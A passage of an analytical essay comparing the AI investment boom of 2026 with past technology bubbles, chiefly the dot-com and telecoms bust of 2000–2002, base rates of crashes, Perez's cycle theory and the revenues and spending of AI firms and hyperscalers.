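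*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), an article by a technology scholar in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes AI adoption so far as following a normal pattern, in which hype leads people to experiment, early adopters show what works, and most others wait until the benefits are obvious. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found no link in employment records through early 2026 between an industry's exposure to language models and its hiring or job losses. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this if AI spreads over about seven years, but they acknowledge that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

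The two sides are partly measuring different things. Much of electricity's delay came from replacing engines, wiring and buildings. AI users can skip most of that because they already own computers, but they still have to reorganize their work, which gave factories most of their gains from electricity. That could take many years, though AI, unlike an electric motor, might shorten the process by helping to redesign the work.

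If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, investors are at greater risk than users. Insull's group failed even though its power stations had paying customers, while some AI companies are borrowing to build data centers before most of their customers have reorganized around AI.

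## The dot-com and telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

Two busts began in 2000, and people usually remember them as one. Dot-com companies, which did business on the web, had little revenue and paid their bills by selling shares. Telecoms carriers had large revenues and borrowed heavily to build fiber-optic networks. The dot-coms became more famous, but Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, put capital investment at $150 billion in the US telecoms bubble and only $10–20 billion in the dot-com bubble.

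### The dot-coms

The Nasdaq Composite, the US share index most closely tied to technology companies, stood at about 750 at the start of 1995. It closed at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, having more than doubled in a year. At the peak, many fast-growing companies traded at 200 or 300 times the next year's expected profits. By October 2002 the index had fallen 78%, to 1,114.11, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015).

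*Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) lists rising interest rates among the triggers of the bust. The Federal Reserve's main rate rose from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and most dot-coms had no current or near-term profits.

A company that depends on selling shares runs out of money soon after investors stop buying them. Pets.com spent $300 million and closed in November 2000, nine months after its shares began trading. The online grocer Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001. US venture capital funds cut their yearly investment in young companies by roughly 80%, from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. The yearly total did not pass the 2000 figure until 2018.

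Amazon could easily have failed too. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 study for the US Department of Commerce by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, reported that Amazon's sales rose from under $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997. Sales reached $2.8 billion in 2000, but the company lost $1.4 billion that year, and its shares fell by more than 90% between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001. Amazon had sold almost $700 million of bonds in Europe in February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq peaked, and a later bond sale might well have failed. It made its first yearly profit in 2003, and its shares regained their 1999 peak in 2009.

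Odlyzko nonetheless calls the dot-coms a "roaring success" for society. He reckons that Yahoo alone, even though it was ailing by 2008, was worth more than all the failures had cost, though that did not help investors who owned only the failures.

### The carriers and their debts

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the telecoms boom to new technology and new regulation, which together made demand very hard to forecast. Congress had opened the industry to more competition in 1996. US broadband providers, including telephone and cable companies, raised their capital expenditure from $55.1 billion in 1996 to $118.1 billion in 2000, according to the trade association USTelecom (2019). In 2003 they spent $57.0 billion, 52% less than at the peak but slightly more than in 1996.

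The telecoms industry built up over $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to the Columbia University economist Noam (2006). Carriers that had borrowed to lay cables owed the same interest however little they could charge for using them, so falling prices hurt carriers even when traffic was growing.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. It had laid the first transatlantic cable built without a consortium of established phone companies, and planned to sell capacity to newcomers at lower prices. The company correctly assumed that traffic would double every year. But rivals who expected traffic to grow about tenfold a year laid their own cables, and prices collapsed. A company can therefore go bankrupt partly because its competitors overestimate demand, even if its own forecast is right. Global Crossing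 also expanded into networks on land and misstated its accounts, so its rivals' forecasts were not the only cause of its failure.

WorldCom, which had more than $30 billion of yearly revenue and about $41 billion of debt, followed into bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest US bankruptcy up to that time. It had recorded some of the fees it paid to use other carriers' lines as capital expenditure. Companies deduct ordinary expenses from profit at once but spread capital expenditure over many years, so this made WorldCom look profitable. It first admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion, and investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false entries of various kinds. Odlyzko thinks insiders could see by 2001 that demand was lacking, and that creative accounting delayed the collapse by about a year.

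The networks kept running under new owners. WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006. Between 2000 and 2004, US companies received $4 billion for international networks that had cost over $30 billion, according to an OECD estimate that the Australian consultancy Caslon cites.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

WorldCom's internet division, UUNET, was also the source of the main justification for the construction, the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The Commerce Department study repeated the claim in its introduction and credited it to UUNET in a later chapter. In 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber therefore could not keep up.

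Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.5, in one year and by a factor of about 25,000 in four years. Traffic that doubles once a year grows 16-fold in four years.

Odlyzko, the historian of the Railway Mania, worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, where he and his colleague Kerry Coffman measured internet traffic and found that it was doubling about once a year. The faster rate had briefly been almost correct. According to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), the main US internet links carried 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 and about 1,500 two years later, a doubling every 112 days. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, but people kept quoting the faster one.

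Simple arithmetic could have disproved the claim. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

Part of the confusion was over what was doubling. Odlyzko (2010) points out that UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet. Even the capacity claim was inflated. In May 2000 UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, spoke of tenfold growth every year while showing slides on which the US network had grown sevenfold.

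Ten years later Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of the replies, newcomers and people at small firms often took the claim seriously, while veterans at large carriers knew by the late 1990s that it was false. The veterans didn't say so in public. Some felt loyal to colleagues at UUNET, and the claim helped engineers get money from their managers. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko persuaded AT&T's internet division that overall traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the division was gaining market share, yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. They had been using their supposed loss of market share to ask for a bigger budget.

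The carriers' second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to everything on their long-distance networks. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about a tenth of their capacity. The first two columns below are Odlyzko's estimates, and the third extends his growth rates for four years.

| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
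|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private company lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, carriers increased the miles of fiber fivefold, which by itself would have left only a modest surplus. But engineers had also learned to send many colors of light down a single fiber. This raised each fiber's potential capacity about 100 times, so total potential capacity grew roughly 500-fold. Better equipment caused most of the glut and made the industry's financial trouble much worse than laying too much fiber would have done alone.

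Estimates of how much fiber was in use vary, partly because a fiber can carry traffic while using very little of its capacity. One estimate put the share in use in 2002 as low as 2.7%. Smith writes that 85–95% of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the bubble burst.

### What kept growing

The crash hardly affected internet traffic. The table compares USTelecom's spending figures with Cisco's estimates of worldwide traffic, as listed in Wikipedia's article *Internet traffic*. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

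| Year | Capital expenditure of US broadband providers | Worldwide traffic (petabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $118.1 billion | 84 |
| 2001 | $111.5 billion | 197 |
| 2002 | $72.0 billion | 405 |
| 2003 | $57.0 billion | 784 |
| 2004 | $57.5 billion | 1,477 |

Traffic grew nearly 18-fold in four years, slightly more than doubling each year, while spending halved. By 2006 traffic had reached about 4,000 petabytes a month, though growth had slowed to around 65% a year. Odlyzko separately estimated that traffic in the United States doubled in both 2001 and 2002.

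Americans kept taking up broadband and online shopping after dot-com companies such as Pets.com failed. American homes and small businesses had 1.8 million high-speed internet lines in December 1999 and 17.4 million three years later, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Does the Residential Broadband Market Need Fixing?* Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000 and 42% in early 2006. Online retail sales roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2006, from about $28 billion to about $110 billion by the Census Bureau's count, although the 2006 total was still less than 3% of all retail sales.

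Chips improved at their usual pace even though worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001. Intel's first Pentium 4, released in November 2000, had 42 million transistors, and its Core 2 Duo, released in July 2006, had 291 million, a doubling about every two years. Clock speeds did stall around 2004 because of heat, and Intel responded by putting several processors on one chip.

### What did not recover

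The Nasdaq took just over 15 years to close above its 2000 record, as the Associated Press' *Nasdaq sets record high, 15 years after dot-com bubble* (2015) reported. Consumer prices had risen by about 38% by then, so the index was still more than a quarter below its peak in real terms. Its membership had also changed, and Apple, which was struggling in 2000, had become its largest company. Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, did not regain its peak share price until December 2025, according to the blog *just a tourist*.

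Telecoms investment has never returned to its 2000 level, even before adjusting for inflation. It came closest in 2022, at $102.4 billion, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* gives a figure of $89.6 billion for 2024.

Equipment makers suffered more than the carriers' customers. Shares in Corning, the largest producer of optical fiber, fell from nearly $100 to about $1, and yearly revenue at Ciena, an optical equipment maker, dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million. Lucent shrank from about 150,000 employees to about 30,000 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

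Their laboratories shrank with them. Noam writes that telecoms research "withered". Lucent owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 2008, Nature reported that only four scientists there still worked on basic physics. During the boom, engineers talked about an "all-optical network", which would route data as light from end to end. Nobody had built one 27 years later, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025).

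Progress in fiber optics slowed. Bell Labs researchers later estimated that the capacity of commercial fiber systems had roughly doubled every year in the 1990s and grew by only about 20% a year afterwards. Lack of money can't fully explain the slowdown, because engineers were also approaching physical limits, and with so much unused fiber there was little reason to buy anything better. The internet as a whole kept improving, mainly because the money for software and chip design came from other budgets.

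### Whether the unused fiber helped anyone

Odlyzko thinks the dot-coms paid off but that the roughly $100 billion spent on long-haul fiber was a waste, apart from some indirect benefits from restructuring the industry. His view is close to the reverse of the popular one, that the telecoms bust left behind cheap fiber on which Google, YouTube and Netflix built their businesses.

His best evidence is that long-distance transport was a small part of the internet's cost. In 2002 he estimated that carrying all US backbone traffic cost about $2 billion a year, while the market for internet connections was worth about $15 billion, excluding home users. Transport accounted for about $3 of a home broadband customer's monthly bill of roughly $40 to $50, so free long-distance fiber could have cut the bill by only a few percent. The expensive part was the connection to each house, and the boom in long-haul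 fiber did not make that cheaper. Of the 17.4 million high-speed lines in December 2002, cable companies provided 11.3 million and phone companies provided 5.5 million over copper wires. About 15,000 were fiber.

The older fiber could also have met demand for some years. Adding the new equipment to the fiber in place at the end of 1997 would have raised its capacity up to 100-fold. Demand was four times its 1997 level by the end of 2001. Had it doubled every year after that, it would have filled the old fiber around the middle of 2006. That date is a rough upper limit, because busy routes would have filled sooner and some old fiber didn't suit the new equipment, but it suggests that much of the new fiber was hardly needed in its first few years.

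Cheap transport mattered more for video. At the 2002 price of $150 a month for each megabit per second, a single video stream of 400 kilobits per second would have cost $60 a month. Online video needed much lower prices, and the surplus probably helped to bring them down. By 2005, Google was looking for unused fiber to buy. But much of the fiber from around 2000 may never have carried any traffic, because better fiber came on the market. The empty pipes buried beside it were more useful. Carriers often buried four pipes and filled only one, so later builders could pull new fiber through the other three without digging.

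EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) credits Google's and Facebook's success after the crash to advertising technology, and Microsoft's to fees for business software. Neither depended on surplus fiber. The fiber left after the bust was useful, but it was worth much less than it had cost, and later companies would probably have managed without most of it.

### Chips that age in years

Fiber that sat unused after the bust was still useful when demand caught up, and AI investors sometimes take comfort from this. The usual objection is that chips are outdated within years, so they could not sit unused for as long.

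An old chip can still be worth running, though. Suppose it uses $1,000 of electricity a year, and a new chip does four times as much work with the same electricity but costs $8,000 a year to own. Doing the old chip's work on the new one would cost a quarter of $9,000, or $2,250, so keeping the old chip is cheaper for anyone who already has it. Its owner could rent it out for at most $1,250 a year more than the electricity costs, which is 84% less than a new chip costs to own. The original investors would lose heavily and users would get cheap computing, much as with the carriers' networks. Once a new chip does ten times the work, however, it can do the old chip's work for $900 a year, which is less than the old chip's electricity costs, so the old chip is no longer worth running. If chips double their output every two years, that happens in less than seven years.

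A glut of chips could therefore help start-ups and university researchers for a few years, but only if they had an immediate use for them. The data centers' buildings and power connections may be the equivalent of the carriers' empty pipes.

Fiber wasn't quite as durable an investment as the comparison implies. The glass lasted for decades, but a given amount of capacity lost its value about as fast as a chip does. Carriers sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, and Odlyzko pointed out during the boom that with traffic doubling every year, a customer would need almost ten times as much within three years. He thought such a contract was good for about three years and that companies should write off its cost over that period.

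A short life also helps the suppliers. In 2002 Odlyzko expected the surplus of optical equipment and routers to be less severe than the surplus of fiber, partly because the equipment would soon be obsolete. Carriers would have to replace it, whereas they might not need more fiber for many years. After an AI bust, Nvidia might face a few terrible years and then a revival as its customers' chips aged. In *The Economist*'s "A history-lover's guide to the market panic over AI" (2025), Odlyzko warned that the technology companies could make those first years worse by selling surplus chips second-hand.

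In the same article he rejected both railways and the internet as guides to AI. He argued that railway and telecoms companies knew early on how they would make money and were wrong only about how much, whereas nobody yet knew what AI's main uses would be. This distinguishes AI more clearly from the telecoms companies than from the dot-coms. In his own 2008 slides, Odlyzko noted that in 2000 most people saw no business in online search or advertising. He also quoted Google's founders, who argued in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users, although Google later made its fortune from search advertising.

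## How often technology booms end in busts

The railway, utility and dot-com booms are famous largely because they crashed, so they can't show how often booms end badly. Suppose half of all technology booms crash, and historians write about 90% of those but only 30% of the booms that fade quietly. Out of 100 booms, they would cover 45 crashes and 15 quiet endings, and their readers would conclude that three quarters of booms crash. Several researchers have tried to reduce this bias by choosing a large set of technologies or industries and checking what happened to each.

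### The odds of a crash

Alina Sorescu and colleagues, in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 37 cases (73%), they found a bubble, meaning that shares in the companies selling the innovation rose sharply and later collapsed. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, got more publicity, or became more useful as other companies made products for it. AI has all three traits, so a bubble in AI shares would be normal and would not show that the technology was disappointing. The sample contains only major innovations, however, so it can't show how often bubbles form around technologies that fail.

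William Gildea studied a broader sample of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Warren and Gildea report that about 200 of the booms in the sample required a physical buildout, and that three in four of those ended in a bust. Share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak, so roughly three in eight buildout booms ended with a fall of more than 58%.

Most of the 800 technologies never had a buildout boom. If none had more than one such boom, only about 150 of them, or 19%, went through this kind of bust. The higher figure is the relevant one for AI because companies are building so many data centers. As in the past busts, investors can buy shares in companies that work only on the new technology, and much of the money for construction comes from outside those companies, often as debt. Warren and Gildea think AI looks healthier than the past busts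 did on current revenue. Gildea's sample is less prone to selection bias than a list of famous bubbles, but probably not free of it, because booms that left bankruptcies behind are easier to find in old records than booms that ended quietly.

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You used a mechanical rule to avoid this problem. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), they searched US share prices from 1926 to 2014 for every industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such run-ups. In 21 of them (53%), the industry's shares then crashed, falling by 40% or more within two years. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from about 20% when an industry had beaten the market by 50 points to about 80% when it had beaten it by 150.

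This is the best base rate of the three because the rule selects run-ups mechanically, without using knowledge of how they ended. But with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 67%, and the range should be wider still because several of the run-ups happened together in the late 1990s. The rule also includes run-ups in any industry, whether or not a new technology caused them.

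Run-ups that didn't end in a crash were often followed by further large gains. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and kept rising for about three more years. As a result, investors who bought after a run-up did not earn unusually low returns on average. Even when a crash came, prices usually rose for some months first.

### Deutsche Bank's five signals

Deutsche Bank's latest Long-Term Asset Return Study covers 19 technologies, from railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. The bank's researchers used AI tools to date the phases of each technology and to analyze thousands of listed companies, according to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026). They tested five signals that trading in a technology's leading shares might be near its peak. The table is based on 财联社's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

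| Signal | Threshold | AI at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Leading shares double in two years | Reached |
| Lead over the market | Leading shares beat the rest by at least 50% over those two years | Reached |
| Valuation | Price-to-earnings ratio exceeds 1.5 times its 20-year average | Reached |
| Dominance of the largest companies | An index weighted by company size beats an equally weighted one by 25% in two years | Not reached |
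| New companies | Number of qualifying shares doubles in three years | Not reached |

The price-to-earnings ratio here is cyclically adjusted, which means dividing share prices by average profits over the previous ten years, after inflation. For the S&P 500 index of large US companies, it was at its highest level ever except for the 2000 peak. *Achtung* (Werther, 2026) lists growing market concentration among the three signals that AI has triggered. This doesn't match the thresholds above, because AI has not reached the one for the signal closest to concentration.

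In past cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. This figure measures how deep the falls were, not how likely one is. It also comes from very few cases, since only 18 technologies besides AI were included and not all of them can have set off exactly three signals. With so few outcomes and five thresholds to choose, some thresholds may fit the past by luck. The bank said that more signals had meant a higher chance of a large fall, but that history did not point to an automatic shakeout in the short term.

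The first two signals closely resemble the rule Greenwood and colleagues used, but require shares to beat the market by less. By their estimates, AI therefore has around a 20% chance of a crash if its shares have only just cleared Deutsche Bank's threshold, and about a 53% chance if they have beaten the market by twice that threshold. They also found that run-ups were more likely to crash when prices were volatile and accelerating, when companies issued many new shares, and when young companies gained most. Deutsche Bank's count of new companies partly covers this, but it may understate the AI boom because many young AI companies have raised money privately.

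Past shakeouts usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of funding, and the bank thought neither was likely soon. That seems optimistic about funding, given that the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates in November 2026. The bank more convincingly pointed out that AI had so far seen hardly any of the bankruptcies and forced mergers common in a shakeout. A December 2026 study of 914 AI companies by Beating likewise found that money had moved between AI themes rather than leaving the field. This is some evidence that investors weren't abandoning AI in general, but the study covers only AI, so it can't show whether investors also switched between themes shortly before earlier crashes.

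AI makes up a larger share of the stock market than nearly all the earlier technologies did. AI shares accounted for about 37% of the value of the 100 largest US companies in 2025 and about 30% at the beginning of December 2026. Only railways have had a larger share, at nearly 80%, and every other technology in the study peaked almost 20 percentage points lower than AI. A 67% fall in AI shares would by itself take about 20% off the value of those 100 companies. Losses that large could lead households and companies to cut their spending, and so help cause the recession that the bank considers a likely trigger.

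### When the gains usually end

The study also suggests when AI shares might stop beating the market. Radiocor's *Deutsche Bank* reports that shares tied to seven earlier computing technologies did best in the first five years after each technology took off commercially, outperforming the market by 10–28% a year. Their lead peaked after about 5.4 years, and by the tenth year they had typically lost around half of it.

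Deutsche Bank dates AI's takeoff to the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which would put the peak of AI's lead around April 2028. AI shares outperformed those of the earlier technologies for most of their first three and a half years, but the 2026 sell-off brought their gains back to a similar level.

Losing half of the lead is much milder than a bust. A share that beats the market by 10% a year for five years ends up 61% ahead, and losing half of that gain leaves it 30% ahead. The share could also lose its lead without falling in price, by rising more slowly than the market.

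The timing depends heavily on the starting date. If the boom is dated from 2012, when the current enthusiasm for machine learning began, AI is already 14 years old, and its shares should have lost much of their lead years ago. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable starting point because it brought AI to the public, but many of the researchers and chips behind it were already attracting investors. The same difficulty affects the older technologies, whose phases the bank's researchers dated with hindsight.

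### What happens to the technology

All these studies define a bust mainly by share prices. EconoFact notes that financial bubbles typically coincide with booms and busts in the real economy, as they did with railroads and dot-coms. Share prices are a poorer guide to technical progress. None of these samples could have included the 1974 AI downturn, because the laboratories had no shares.

Two of Gildea's examples had very different outcomes. After the British bicycle boom of the 1890s, many manufacturers failed, but the survivors cut their prices and more people could afford to ride. After the American nuclear power boom, starting in 1979, utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years and canceled many they had already ordered. Construction costs had soared, high interest rates made long projects expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners expected.

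Even so, American nuclear plants generated about three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1980, because utilities finished reactors already under construction and learned to run them for more of the year. A forecaster who looked only at use would have missed that construction of new designs had almost stopped. Nuclear power is therefore a better model for a severe AI slowdown than the railways.

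The comparison with nuclear power has limits, since a reactor takes many years to build and needs a government license, while AI developers can train a new model in months. But the nuclear case disproves the claim that busts never set a technology back. These samples can't show how often the nuclear outcome occurs. Estimating that would require data on technical performance, such as unit cost or speed, before and after each bust, for technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded.

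### Perez and the two halves of a revolution

The economist Carlota Perez thinks a crash is a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she described five technological revolutions, each lasting roughly half a century. The first half of each is the installation period, in which investors fund new companies and networks, and share prices eventually rise beyond what profits justify. A crash follows, and then a turning point in which governments change the rules that allowed excessive speculation. In the deployment period, companies that make and use the technology replace speculators in directing investment, and the benefits spread through the economy.

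| Revolution | Start | Crash | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized cotton and canals | 1771 | 1793 | 22 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 18 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1893 | 18 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 21 |
| Computers and telecoms | 1971 | 2000 | 29 |

In Perez's view, technology cycles repeat in the same order because investors chase novelty while institutions take decades to adapt. People also have to learn a new "common sense" about what makes a good business or a sensible career. This fits the slow payoff from electric motors in factories. The blogger michaelburnett3 points out in *Understanding Technological Revolutions* that Perez does not claim the cycles are equally long or that their outcomes are fixed.

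Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued in 1984 that anyone proposing long technological cycles has to show what causes them, why they last as long as they do, and why they should recur. Perez's five cases are too few to do this convincingly, especially since she chose the starting dates knowing when the crashes came.

Two of the best-known busts also fit Perez's scheme badly. The American railroad crash of 1873 came well after the crash she assigns to railways, and just before the next revolution in her scheme began. The utility crash of the 1930s struck an industry that belongs to her third revolution, whose crash she places in the 1890s. Perez can reasonably answer that she is describing whole economies, and that the United States was catching up with Britain in the railway age, but each such allowance makes her theory harder to test. She also treats the financial crisis of 2008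 as part of the same long turning point as the crash of 2000, which makes testing harder still.

Perez's theory gives no clear support for an AI crash in the late 2020s. In 2024 she wrote that AI is a major development within the computer revolution, not the start of a new one. If so, the crash her theory predicts has already happened, and AI should be part of the deployment period. If AI is a sixth revolution, the gaps in the table would place its crash between 2030 and 2041 for a start in 2012, and between 2040 and 2051 for a start in 2022. An earlier crash would look more like the end of Britain's first railway boom, in 1836–1837.

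### A mathematical model of repeated overshoot

Mathematical models can also produce recurring busts. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built one in three stages. In the first, each technology grows quickly, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Progress in related technologies raises the ceiling, which never comes down, so growth can start again. Their standard version has ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. It imitates the history of computer chips, whose clock speeds leveled off while transistor counts kept rising.

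The second stage describes the market for a single product:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/u) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Here b is how much supply each unit of investment creates, u is the ceiling on demand, and α is how easily supply sells. The other parameters set how fast supply wears out, demand recovers and investment fades. Sales attract investment, which adds supply. The extra supply uses up demand faster than demand recovers, so sales and investment fall. Supply then shrinks, demand builds up again, and the next boom begins.

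If r, c and d are all 1, the outcome depends only on α × b × u. When this value is below 1, the product dies out. Between 1 and about 5.4, supply, demand and investment can settle at steady levels. Above that, the steady state is unstable and the market swings between boom and bust. A larger market and more productive investment therefore make busts more likely, because both draw in more supply than demand can support.

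The third stage combines the first two. Roman and Bertolotti find that its booms and busts become chaotic if investment is too high or progress spreads too quickly between technologies. This makes sense because related technologies that keep raising the ceiling will eventually push a market past the point where it is stable. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow large over time, so even someone who knew the right equations could not predict far in advance when a bust would come.

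Roman and Bertolotti warn that disillusionment, regulation or stagnation during such a cycle could bring on a new AI winter. They recommend restraining investment during booms and raising public funding when private investment falls. The advice may be sound, but their model is weak evidence for such a winter. They looked for the simplest equations that would produce cycles, so we can learn little about AI from the cycles that result. They also give every technology in the network the same growth and diffusion rates, and they assume that demand returns after a sale as hunger returns after a meal. The market equations leave out lenders and share prices, which largely determined how the railway and telecoms busts unfolded.

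The paper's evidence of boom and bust comes from 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which record ownership of digital items such as pictures. NFTs are a poor test for AI because buyers mostly wanted to resell them and had little practical use for them. The data also end in April 2021, before the largest NFT boom and the collapse that followed.

Investment in the model recovers as soon as demand does, because the equations leave out researchers quitting the field and funders losing faith in it. The "winter" in the paper's title is therefore closer to a bust followed by another boom.

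## The AI boom at the end of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had large and fast-growing revenue but spent far more than they took in. The five biggest builders of data centers planned capital expenditure of up to $828 billion for the year, while the two leading developers of AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. AI shares fell sharply from October, but as of the latest company reports, spending had not fallen and use was still growing.

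### Revenue and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Government grants paid for most AI research in the early 1970s. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay for theirs with money from customers and investors, in very different proportions. Most of the OpenAI figures below come from press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The operating loss is a Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The Anthropic figures come from its prospectus, as summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

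| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | Almost 3 times | About 12 times |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and, for Anthropic, a charge for matching employees' charitable donations. On this measure, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in, while Anthropic made a profit.

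Amazon's sales grew ninefold from 1996 to 1997, but they started at less than $16 million. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, starting from $1.4 billion. Its growth has slowed since the second quarter, when revenue rose 144%. Anthropic also depends on a few other companies. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing products. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue for the year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

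Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, according to CNBC, as quoted in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*. Most of it was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it recorded the notes' rising value as a cost. OpenAI's accounts have a similar problem. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put its 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. The operating loss best reflects what the business costs to run.

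OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company expects $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, which would mean slightly faster growth in 2027 than in 2026, from a much larger base. Dina reported that it also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In July it had told investors to expect a total outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI can't carry out its present plans without several more large rounds of outside funding.

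### Run-rate revenue

AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. OpenAI told investors that it ended September 2026 with a run rate of about $50 billion, which implies monthly revenue of about $4.2 billion. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, and it forecasts revenue of $35 billion for the calendar year. All three figures can be correct, because revenue was growing and the $50 billion figure is based on only the latest sales.

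A run rate estimates annual revenue by assuming that the latest month or quarter will repeat for a full year. In the quarter that ended in March 1986, the computer maker Symbolics had revenue of $30.8 million, a run rate of $123 million. Its revenue in the next fiscal year was $103.7 million. A large one-time order or a temporary offer can also inflate a run rate by raising revenue for a single month.

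By OpenAI's own figures, its revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, or $22.4 billion in total. If sales stayed at September's level, the fourth quarter would add $12.5 billion and bring the year to $34.9 billion, almost exactly the company's forecast. The forecast may be cautious, OpenAI may expect hardly any growth after September, or its run rate may include something that its revenue does not. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) reports an October finding by the Financial Times that the run rate was about $20 billion below earlier press figures, and attributes the gap to method.

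The two companies' revenues are also harder to compare than they appear in the table, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80.

### Spending by the largest builders

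Most of the spending on data centers comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the plans that four companies gave in late October. It is also the source for the third-quarter figures below, except Microsoft's, which comes from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026).

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
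|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total for the quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. In January the four had planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reached $828 billion by taking the top of each range and adding as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

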